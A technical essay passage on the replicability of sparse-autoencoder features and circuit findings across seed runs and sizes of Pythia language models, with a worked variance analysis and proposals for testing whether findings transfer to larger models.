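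$$\hat p_i = \frac{\text{number of other autoencoders with a match for feature } i}{95}$$

The average stability estimate was about 0.75. A feature counts as stable if its estimate is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. About half of the features were stable and about a tenth were unstable. In Pythia-160M-deduped, autoencoders with 16,384 features had 42 to 51 percent stable features and 6 to 14 percent unstable ones, depending on the layer.

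They also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, and the share of features that recurred fell sharply, though automatic explanations of the features could still score well. Recurrence therefore reflects something about what the model has learned that explanation scores can miss.

The closest evidence for the 70M seed runs comes from *Neighbor Crowding*, which used pythia-70m-deduped. The researchers trained TopK autoencoders with 8,192 features on the residual stream after the third layer, using three tool seeds and a billion tokens of text in a fixed order. A TopK autoencoder keeps only the $k$ most active features for each token and sets the rest to zero. The table gives the share of features in one autoencoder that had a match in both of the others.

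| Active features per token ($k$) | Features that recur in both | Features that never fire |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64.2% | 0.17% |
| 128 | 55.7% | 1.4% |
| 256 | 3.4% | 69.3% |

Features that never fire explain only part of the collapse at 256, because only about 16 percent of the features that do fire recur. A likely reason is that many different sets of 256 directions can rebuild a vector of 512 numbers about equally well, so separate training runs can end with different sets. A researcher who used such autoencoders to compare the 70M seed runs would find that almost nothing replicated, even if the models were identical.

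At the two lower settings, the matches look real because matched features fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90 between their activity. Features also recurred more often after more training. With $k = 64$, among features that recurred in both of the other autoencoders or in neither, the share that recurred in both rose from 15 percent after 50 million tokens to 76 percent after a billion.

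These figures probably overstate how well features recur. In each of the three studies, the autoencoders processed their text in the same order, and *Neighbor Crowding* warns that this makes them easier to match. Independent research groups would be unlikely to use the same order.

Researchers may be able to predict which features will recur without training more autoencoders. The best single predictor in *Neighbor Crowding* was how close a feature's direction is to its ten nearest neighbors in the same autoencoder. Given one feature that recurred and one that didn't, this measure ranked the recurring one higher about 82 percent of the time. Combining six such measures raised this to 87 percent. Features in crowded regions recurred more often than isolated ones, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. The prediction rule carried over from the 70M model to the 160M model with almost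 no loss, so it could be a first filter on all nine seed runs that takes little compute.

### Do the unstable features matter?

Unstable features may be harmless because the model hardly uses them. Gerasimov and colleagues offer some support for this, finding that removing stable features damaged GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features also tended to respond to superficial patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 39 percent of their automatic explanations, compared with 11 percent for the stable features.

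Although the unstable features pointed in different directions from one autoencoder to the next, together they covered much the same region of the activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data made from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, where 20 of those features lay in a single plane. The autoencoders found the other 80 almost every time. They also found the plane, but divided it up differently in each run, so a feature within it recurred only about a quarter of the time. If the same happens in real models, a claim about the whole region could replicate even when claims about its individual features don't.

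More worryingly, Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that only 9 percent of the 50 most important features in Pythia-160M had a match in another autoencoder. They measured a feature's importance by how much the model's predictions worsened when it was removed. The results were similar for GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and two larger Pythia models, even though the autoencoders for these models shared 47 to 63 percent of their features overall.

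The cause is a few extremely large values in the residual stream, which put most of the variance along a single direction. An autoencoder can rebuild that direction in many ways. If the direction is the first of three coordinates, one autoencoder might add the features (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0) to get (1.2, 0, 0). Another might add (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8) to get the same total. The cosine between a feature from the first pair and one from the second is only 0.36, so no feature in one pair matches a feature in the other. Removing one feature from a pair also leaves part of the other feature uncancelled, and the resulting error makes the removed feature look important.

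This doesn't contradict Gerasimov and colleagues, because the problem affects only about 1 percent of features. Across all features, Delisle and Tan found a weak positive correlation between importance and recurrence. But researchers often study the features that rank highest in importance, and in these models most of those features don't recur.

A fairly simple fix is to remove the dominant direction before training the autoencoder and add it back to the output afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of top-50 features that recur to between 73 and 99.5 percent. The share of all features that recur stayed between 44 and 68 percent, so most of the ordinary instability remained.

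### Good scores with different features

Two autoencoders can both have high reconstruction scores without having found the same features. One reason is that the dominant direction contains about 93 percent of the variance at the layer of Pythia-160M that Delisle and Tan studied. An autoencoder that reconstructed this direction perfectly could miss 15 percent of the remaining variance and still have an explained variance of 99 percent.

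Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, show that scores and features also improve at different rates. With the model and training settings fixed, they compared autoencoders trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. In one version for Gemma-2-2B, the autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens scored 0.993 for preserving the model's predictions, and the reference scored 0.995. Yet by Paulo and Belrose's rule, autoencoders of the same type trained on 5 million tokens shared only 28 percent of their features with the reference.

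For Pythia-160M, the shares after 50 million tokens were 32 percent for a standard autoencoder, which penalizes total activity, and 15 percent for a variant of TopK. Ghosh and colleagues prove that, given more data, two autoencoders will eventually learn the same features if only one set of features is optimal and training finds it. The results with different tool seeds suggest that one of these conditions often fails, at least for TopK autoencoders.

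Their experiment varied the amount of text, not the tool seed. The autoencoders probably started from the same random weights, because two of the three matched pairs they describe have the same feature number in both autoencoders, which would be very unlikely otherwise. With different tool seeds, the shares might have been even lower.

### Repeated circuit searches

Circuit searches have the same problem. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* extracted 75 circuits from the original runs of five Pythia models, all for the task of copying a token from an earlier sequence. The search method went through the connections between a model's components and deleted each one that barely affected the output. For each model, the weights, task and deletion threshold stayed fixed, and only the prompts changed. The researchers drew three fresh samples for each of five groups of prompts: four each limited to words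 in a certain frequency range, and one mixed.

The overlap between two circuits $A$ and $B$ is the number of connections in both, divided by the number in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

| Model | Same frequency range | Different frequency ranges |
|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 |

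An overlap of 0.385 means that two circuits of equal size share about 56 percent of their connections, while 0.795 means they share about 89 percent. The circuits for common and rare words therefore look quite different in the larger models, but two circuits for equally common words differ almost as much, so nearly all of the difference comes from the particular sample of prompts.

The different circuits also seem to do the same job. The researchers took the connections found for only one group of prompts and added them to the connections common to all groups. The added connections helped with the other groups 81 to 97 percent as much as with the original one. A comparison of seed runs should therefore include a similar test of what the circuits do, because low overlap between circuits could come entirely from the prompts.

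The 70M model has the most consistent circuits, which is encouraging for work on the seed runs. Part of this consistency comes from the circuits' size, since they retain 31 percent of all connections, but two random sets of that size would overlap by only about 0.18. The model's low accuracy on the task is a bigger reason for caution.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* deliberately looked for different circuits in GPT-2 while keeping the model's weights fixed. It used sentences like those about Anna and Tom, in which the model has to choose the correct name. After finding one circuit, the researchers searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and both chose the correct name every time. They shared only 96 connections, an overlap of 4.1 percent. Two random sets of those sizes would share about 46.

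Because of the penalty, this result shows how different two working circuits can be, but not how much two ordinary searches would differ. It is also unclear whether the intact model uses both circuits. Deleting the first one left 93 percent of the second in place, yet accuracy fell to 46 percent, which is about chance. Perhaps the 96 shared connections are essential, or perhaps the second circuit works only when the search has disabled the rest of the model. The same method also produced a working circuit with just three connections, so I suspect such searches sometimes build a shortcut the model doesn't normally use.

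Random controls can be unstable too. In the Pythia-1B control from *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, the weights, the prompts and the number of heads removed from each layer stayed fixed, and only the random choice of heads changed. The intact model scored 4 percent, but removing one random set of heads raised the score to 36 percent, an improvement that follow-up tests failed to explain. The eight other sets gave scores from under 1 percent to 28 percent. In OLMo, another 1B model, all eight scores were between 0.75 and 1.95 percent. A single random control would have been adequate for OLMo but badly misleading for Pythia, and researchers could only have discovered this by repeating the control.

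### Three autoencoders on each of nine runs

All of these repetitions used a fixed model. Studies that compare training seeds usually have the opposite limitation, because they apply the method only once to each model. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, for example, six 51M models trained from different seeds learned to retrieve a code word from earlier in the text. The method picked out four heads in the first layer of one model and four heads in the last two layers of another.

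One search per model is not enough to tell how much of this seemingly clear difference comes from the models themselves. In the second model, removing the heads the method had picked lowered accuracy from 53 to 27 percent, but removing four first-layer heads it hadn't picked lowered accuracy slightly more, to 25 percent. The method may have missed part of the circuit, or removing any four first-layer heads might do this much damage. The experiment on that model had no random control for the first layer, so it can't rule out the second explanation.

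A nested design solves this problem by repeating the method several times within each model. For the 70M seed runs, a researcher could train three autoencoders on each of the nine models, 27 in total. Each autoencoder should have its own tool seed and text order. Using the same three tool seeds for every model could create false matches, as probably happened with McCann's autoencoders.

Let $y_{ij}$ be the score of autoencoder $j$ on model $i$. The score could be anything that makes sense for a single autoencoder, such as how accurately its best feature detects past-tense verbs. Then

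$$y_{ij} = \mu + m_i + t_{ij}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $m_i$ is the amount by which model $i$ differs from it, and $t_{ij}$ is the variation between autoencoders on the same model. Their variances are $\sigma_m^2$ and $\sigma_t^2$. The scores below are invented.

| Seed run | First autoencoder | Second | Third | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | 68 | 53 | 60 |
| 2 | 62 | 71 | 65 | 66 |
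| 3 | 77 | 65 | 68 | 70 |
| 4 | 73 | 66 | 77 | 72 |
| 5 | 66 | 66 | 54 | 62 |
| 6 | 66 | 72 | 66 | 68 |
| 7 | 65 | 80 | 77 | 74 |
| 8 | 68 | 58 | 66 | 64 |
| 9 | 67 | 62 | 72 | 67 |

The variation within models comes from comparing each score with its own model's average. The squared differences add up to 648. Each model contributes two independent differences, which makes 18 in all, so

$$MS_{\text{within}} = \frac{648}{18} = 36$$

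This estimates $\sigma_t^2$. The variation between models comes from comparing the nine averages with the overall average of 67. Those squared differences add up to 168, and

$$MS_{\text{between}} = \frac{3 \times 168}{8} = 63$$

The averages would vary somewhat even if the models were identical, because each one is based on only three autoencoders. The expected value of $MS_{\text{between}}$ is $\sigma_t^2 + 3\sigma_m^2$, so the estimate for the models alone is

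$$\sigma_m^2 = \frac{63 - 36}{3} = 9$$

The standard deviation is therefore 3 points between models and 6 points between autoencoders on the same model. Only 20 percent of the total variance (9 out of 45) comes from differences between models.

Suppose the researcher had trained only the first autoencoder on each model. The variance of the nine scores in that column estimates $\sigma_m^2 + \sigma_t^2$, and no analysis of those scores alone can separate the two parts. The scores have a standard deviation of 5.4 points, and the researcher could easily mistake all of that variation for an effect of the training seed. The researcher would also conclude that run 7 is slightly below average, when it has the highest average of all the runs. Training nine autoencoders on a single model would estimate only $\sigma_t^2$, so it couldn't show how much the models differ.

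One autoencoder per model is still acceptable for estimating the overall average, because the spread of the nine scores includes both kinds of variation and so gives a valid standard error. Training three per model would lower the standard error from 2.2 points to 1.5, but, as with extra prompts, adding more could never lower it below a fixed limit, which is 1.0 here.

Even with 27 autoencoders, the models' share of the variance is very uncertain. If the scores are normally distributed, its 95 percent interval runs from 0 to about 67 percent. Differences this large between models would also occur about 15 percent of the time if the models were all the same (an $F$ ratio of 63/36, or 1.75). The result would be clearer if the models differed more or the autoencoders were more stable, which is a good reason to choose a small $k$ and train the autoencoders for longer.

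### Comparing features in the nested design

The same 27 autoencoders can show whether individual features recur across models. They form 351 pairs, 27 on the same model and 324 on different models. To compare a pair on different models, the researcher first has to undo the rotation between the two residual streams. If pairs on the same model share 70 percent of their features and pairs on different models share 42 percent, the method alone accounts for the drop from 100 to 70 percent, and changing the model accounts for the further drop to 42 percent. The fair baseline for the 42 percent is therefore 70 percent. A poor estimate of the rotation would also lower the figure for different models.

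Failing to find a particular feature with three autoencoders trained on the second model is much stronger evidence that the model lacks it than failing with one. Suppose the model does represent the feature, and each autoencoder has an independent 90 percent chance of finding it. A single autoencoder would miss it 10 percent of the time, but all three would miss it only 0.1 percent of the time. If the chance were 50 percent, all three would miss it 12.5 percent of the time, so failing to find it would be weak evidence that the model lacks it.

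It is therefore best to start with features that recur in all three autoencoders on the first model. This filter isn't perfect, because a feature with a 50 percent chance of recurring in each of the other two autoencoders would still appear in both a quarter of the time. Training a few more autoencoders on that model would take little compute and remove more of these unreliable features before searching the other eight models.

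## What 70M models can and cannot say about larger ones

The nine seed runs at 70M can show whether a finding recurs across seeds at that size, but not whether it holds in larger models. A 12B model could lack a head that appears in all nine runs. Larger models also have more capacity, so they could all learn a head that appears in only four of the 70M runs.

### Why one large run is not enough

Van der Wal and colleagues released seed runs only up to 410M parameters, so researchers can't tell whether a difference between larger models comes from their size or their seeds.

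Suppose removing a certain kind of head costs a 410M model 30 points of accuracy and a 1B model 12 points. Let $\mu$ be the average effect at a given size, and $u$ the amount by which one run differs from that average. The gap between the two runs is

$$y_{\text{1B}} - y_{\text{410M}} = (\mu_{\text{1B}} - \mu_{\text{410M}}) + (u_{\text{1B}} - u_{\text{410M}})$$

The researcher wants the first bracket but can measure only the sum of the two. If the standard deviation between seeds is $\sigma$ at both sizes, the second bracket has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, or about $1.41\sigma$. Averaging nine runs at 410M lowers this to about $1.05\sigma$, and no number of extra runs of the smaller model can bring it below $\sigma$.

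Seeds still matter at larger sizes, at least for benchmark scores. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) compares eight seeds of 1.3B models trained on 100 billion tokens and reports large differences in accuracy, even among runs that shared their data order and differed only in their starting weights. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to choose training data, found standard deviations of up to 2 percentage points between 1B runs.

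The direction of an effect can also depend on the seed. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether models benefit from training on artificial bracket sequences before ordinary text. In one 3B configuration, this extra training improved word-for-word retrieval of text with two seeds and slightly worsened it with a third.

Few researchers repeat training runs at this scale. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) describes independent seeds as uncommon in pretraining comparisons. It used three seeds for most of its configurations at 360M, 1.3B and 3.1B parameters. In one 1.3B configuration, one of the three runs diverged.

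The deduplicated Pythia model at each size is an imperfect substitute for a second seed, because it trained on different text and probably began from the same weights as the standard model (1234 was the default seed). Finding the same result in both models is therefore weaker evidence of replication than finding it in two runs with different seeds.

### The case for transfer

The most direct evidence that circuits carry over between sizes is a study of Pythia's original runs. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed four tasks through training:

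- choosing the correct name in sentences like the one about Anna and Tom
- choosing "he" or "she" to refer back to a named person
- completing a sentence about a war that began in 1732 with a later year
- choosing "are" rather than "is" after "The keys on the cabinet"

The researchers tested behavior in models up to 12B and searched for circuits in models from 70M to 2.8B. They used gradients to estimate how much each connection between components mattered, then looked for the smallest set of high-scoring connections that kept at least 80 percent of the model's performance.

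Models of different sizes mostly learned each task after a similar amount of training, and the relevant attention heads appeared at similar times. Induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens in most models. Name-mover heads, which copy the correct name to the end of the sentence, appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens. Pythia's checkpoints are widely spaced, so they could hide large timing differences between models.

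The original models' shared data order might have helped align their timing, but for simple heads it is probably not the main reason, since 1-back heads follow the same schedule in the seed runs.

Tigges and colleagues examined the algorithm itself only for the name task. In the finished 160M model, induction heads detect the repeated name. Their output goes to "S-inhibition" heads, which steer the name-mover heads away from that name. Copy-suppression heads lower the repeated name's score directly. The researchers measured the importance of each step with a ratio:

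$$\frac{\text{effect of disrupting the heads in this step}}{\text{effect of disrupting every component that could feed the next step}}$$

The ratios were generally above 50 percent in every model from 160M to 2.8B, and above 70 percent for the heads that act directly on the names. They stayed fairly stable during training even as individual heads changed function. One name-mover head in the 160M model began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and stopped at about 30 billion, but the algorithm showed no matching change.

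The match between sizes was not perfect. The larger models also used duplicate-token heads, which detect repetition directly, but the 160M model did not.

Tigges and colleagues left the 70M model out of this comparison because it never learned the name task, although the paper's abstract describes models from 70M upwards. The evidence for a shared algorithm therefore comes only from models of 160M and larger, on one task, with one run per size.

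They also report that larger models have larger circuits, with a correlation between model size and circuit size that ranges from 0.60 to 0.90 depending on the task. With six model sizes, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant, and only the correlation for the task about years does. The trend is plausible, but these figures alone are weak evidence for it.

### Later tests

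Later work supports the claim about timing better than the claim about algorithms. Trott found that 1-back heads emerged at around the same step in models from 14M to 410M parameters, and Michaelov and colleagues found that behavioral phases came in the same order in models up to 12B. These phases describe only the models' predictions, so they are indirect evidence about circuits.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares the search method that Tigges and colleagues used with a slower one on a copying task. In models above 160M, their method recovered only 2 to 15 percent of the model's accuracy when limited to the circuit sizes that the slower method found, while the slower method recovered 79 to 99 percent. Tigges and colleagues required 80 percent recovery, which should exclude failures that bad, but their method may have kept many connections that the models don't need.

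The same paper offers some support for transfer. For each model, the researchers isolated the connections shared by most of the circuits they found in it. On the copying task, this core kept at least 99 percent of the circuit's performance at every size except 70M. On a task about matching verbs to subjects, it kept nearly all of the accuracy at all five sizes. The 70M model may therefore resemble larger ones on some tasks but not others.

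Results from small models can also be a good guide to which option will work best at a larger size. Magnusson and colleagues trained models on 25 corpora and tested whether the better of two corpora at 150M was also better at 1B. This held for about 80 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. That is useful for choosing data, but a researcher extrapolating a single finding would want higher accuracy.

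### Abilities that small models lack

If none of the 70M runs can do a task, nine seeds are no more useful than one. Copying from a repeated sequence is a borderline case, since the original 70M run got only 30 to 67 percent of the answers right, while larger models are almost perfect. Harder tasks require larger models. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), which studies the order in which abilities emerge, excluded every Pythia model below 410M because of poor performance.

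Some patterns appear only in much larger models. Biderman and colleagues tested the deduplicated models on trivia questions and simple arithmetic problems, and counted how often the relevant names or numbers had occurred in the text each model had been trained on so far. After step 65,000, models of 2.8B and above did better on questions about common terms than on questions about rare ones. This link was largely absent from the smaller models.

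The smaller models were unlikely to show a link between how common a term is and how accurately they answer questions about it, because those below 1B parameters rarely answered correctly, even with up to 16 worked examples in the prompt. Suppose a model gets 0.5 percent of questions about rare terms right and 1.5 percent of questions about common terms. With 200 questions of each kind, we would expect one correct answer for rare terms and three for common ones. That difference is too small to detect the link, even though accuracy triples.

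The term-frequency result comes from one run per size, but it is unlikely to be due to a lucky seed. If three of the eight sizes had shown the link at random, they would have been the three largest only one time in 56. The exact cutoff is less certain, since another 1.4B run might have shown the link too.

The timing is also uncertain. These models share a data order, so something in the text around step 65,000 could have caused the change in all three. A second 2.8B run with a different seed and data order would test this, but Pythia doesn't have one.

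Frequency matters more in larger models for answers to trivia questions, but less for next-word predictions in ordinary text. In Michaelov and colleagues' study, the smaller models' predictions stayed closer to simple word frequencies.

An effect can also keep its direction across sizes while changing in strength. Biderman and colleagues repeated the last 7 percent of training for four sizes, from 70M to 6.9B, after replacing masculine pronouns in the text with feminine ones. This reduced the models' preference for stereotyped answers on a test of occupational stereotypes at every size, and at 6.9B it reversed the preference. A researcher with only the 70M model could have predicted that the preference would weaken in larger models, but not that it would reverse.

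### What a failure at 70M means

A failure to find a mechanism at 70M doesn't refute a claim about a larger model, because the small model may lack the capacity for it. The 12B model has about 600 times as many parameters outside the embeddings, and 1,440 attention heads to the 70M model's 48. Its 36 layers also allow computations with many more successive steps.

The result is more informative when the 70M runs can do the task but don't use the proposed mechanism. That would refute the claim that every model with the ability needs the mechanism, but larger models might still use it.

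A success at 70M also may not carry over to larger models. A larger model may have several components that can do the same job, so removing one may do little harm, as with the word-sense heads at 410M in *Start Making Sense(s)*.

### What else changes with size

Pythia's models differ in training tokens per parameter as well as in size. The last column of the table shows the 300 billion training tokens divided by each model's total parameters.

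| Size | Layers | Width of residual stream | Heads per layer | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 | 512 | 8 | 4,300 |
| 160M | 12 | 768 | 12 | 1,800 |
| 410M | 24 | 1,024 | 16 | 740 |
| 1B | 16 | 2,048 | 8 | 300 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 2,048 | 16 | 210 |
| 2.8B | 32 | 2,560 | 32 | 110 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 4,096 | 32 | 44 |
| 12B | 36 | 5,120 | 40 | 25 |

The 1B model has fewer layers and heads than the 410M model, so if a circuit changes between these two sizes, the cause could be the shape of the network rather than its size. Comparing 410M with 1.4B is easier to interpret, because they have the same number of layers and heads and differ mainly in width. The same is true of 2.8B and 6.9B. Among the sizes with seed runs, 31M and 70M also match in layers and heads, so researchers can use them to test the effect of width with nine seeds at each size.

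The small models were also trained on far more tokens per parameter than the large ones. Magnusson and colleagues give 100 tokens per parameter as five times the ratio that makes the best use of computing power, so the best ratio is about 20. The 12B model was trained at close to that ratio, and the 70M model at over 200 times that ratio. Some differences between the small and large models, including the small models' late decline, may therefore be due to the amount of training relative to size.

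### Limits that have nothing to do with size

Even the 12B model is a poor stand-in for a current language model, partly because its design dates from 2023. Biderman and colleagues ran the attention and feedforward layers in parallel at every size because the largest models of the time did, although the usual advice was to avoid this in models below 6B parameters.

Pythia was trained on mostly English text, and on much less text than newer models. The 1B model in OLMo 2, an open family from the Allen Institute for AI, trained on about 4 trillion tokens, more than 13 times as many as Pythia. Pythia's training sequences were also short, so it is a poor guide to how models handle long documents.

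EleutherAI trained Pythia only to predict the next token. The suite has no versions with instruction tuning, which uses examples of good responses, or reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. Pythia seeds therefore can't show how a model learns to refuse a request, or what happens to a base model's circuits when a company turns it into an assistant.

OLMo is a better choice for those questions. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists public OLMo 2 checkpoints from 1B to 32B after instruction tuning and after training on preferences between responses. The 1B model also has a checkpoint from a later stage of reinforcement learning. OLMo 3 has similar releases. Both sets of releases let researchers follow one model through its later training, but they don't include pretraining runs repeated with different seeds.

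### Repeated runs above 410M

The most useful public set of repeated runs above 410M is also from Ai2. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained and released twenty 1B models for *Signal and Noise*. Ten differ in their starting weights and ten in their data order. Pythia's decoupled runs were supposed to separate the same two factors at 160M, but with far fewer runs in each group. The researchers used the 1B models to study benchmark scores, and an obvious next step would be to compare the models' heads and circuits.

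DataDecide has three complete 1B runs for each of its 25 corpora. The starting weights and data order change together, as in the ordinary Pythia seed runs. At smaller sizes, Magnusson and colleagues stopped the second and third runs early, so researchers would need to compare checkpoints that all three runs reached. Three seeds provide little evidence about how common a mechanism is, but the 25 corpora make the set well suited to testing whether it depends on the training text.

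LAION's *OPEN-SCI-REF 0.01* includes somewhat larger models, with 1.3B and 1.7B parameters, trained on up to 1 trillion tokens. It provides intermediate checkpoints, but its purpose is to compare datasets rather than seeds.

Above these sizes, researchers might be able to estimate the variation between seeds from a single run. Heineman and colleagues found that benchmarks whose scores fluctuated a lot over a run's last checkpoints also varied a lot between seeds. The fluctuations explained 82 percent of the differences between benchmarks in how much scores varied with starting weights, and 86 percent of the differences in how much they varied with data order. This method could work for a measure such as copying accuracy, but it would probably fail for a head's position. A head can stay in layer 3 throughout one run and in layer 4 throughout another, so the last checkpoints of either run would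 show no variation.

Training the repeated 1B runs that Pythia lacks would take a lot of compute, but it is possible. The twenty Ai2 models took about 23,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, or about 1,150 hours each to train on roughly 100 billion tokens. At that rate, training nine 1B models on Pythia's 300 billion tokens would take about 31,000 GPU-hours.

### A ladder from 70M upwards

A researcher can test a claim on the existing models in stages, starting with the sizes that have seed runs. The first should be the smallest size at which nearly all the runs can do the task. That might be 70M for copying a repeated sequence, if the prompts are easy enough, and is probably 160M for the name task.

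| Models | If the finding holds | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Nine seed runs at 70M | It is common in 70M Pythia models | It is not reliable at 70M, but may still hold in larger models |
| Nine seed runs each at 160M and 410M | It survives a sixteenfold increase in parameters outside the embeddings | It depends on size or shape, since the seed runs show how much chance contributes |
| Single runs from 1B to 12B | At least one model of each size has it | At least one larger model lacks it, because of either size or seed |
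| Ai2's twenty 1B models | It is not peculiar to Pythia's recipe | It may depend on the recipe, the text or the size |

The researcher should decide in advance how to treat the two unusual 410M runs. It also makes sense to decide beforehand whether a claim about position refers to layer number or relative depth, since the researcher can use the 160M and 410M seed runs to distinguish the two.

In an invented example, removing a head lowers accuracy by an average of 24 points at 70M, 20 at 160M and 16 at 410M, with a standard deviation of 6 points across seeds at each size. A straight line fitted to the 27 results falls by 6.6 points for every tenfold increase in non-embedding parameters. If model size had no effect, a slope this steep would occur about 1 percent of the time.

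Extending the line to 1.4B predicts a drop of 12 points. For a single new run, the 95 percent prediction interval is

$$12 \pm 2.06 \times 6 \times \sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{27} + 0.22} \approx 12 \pm 14$$

Here 0.22 is the penalty for extrapolating beyond 410M. The interval runs from −2 to 26 points, so the 1.4B model could show no effect, or the same effect as the 70M models, without contradicting the trend. The calculation assumes that the line continues and that the spread between seeds stays the same. An abrupt change like the one in the term-frequency result would violate the first assumption, and one run isn't enough to check the second.

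A yes-or-no claim is a little easier to support. If all five Pythia models from 1B to 12B have the mechanism, and the true rate is the same at each size, the 95 percent lower bound on that rate is 55 percent ($0.05^{1/5}$). That bound is somewhat too high, because the five models share a data order and so are not fully independent. Testing the ten Ai2 models with different starting weights would give a firmer answer at 1B. If all ten had the mechanism, the bound would be 74 percent for models with that recipe and data order.
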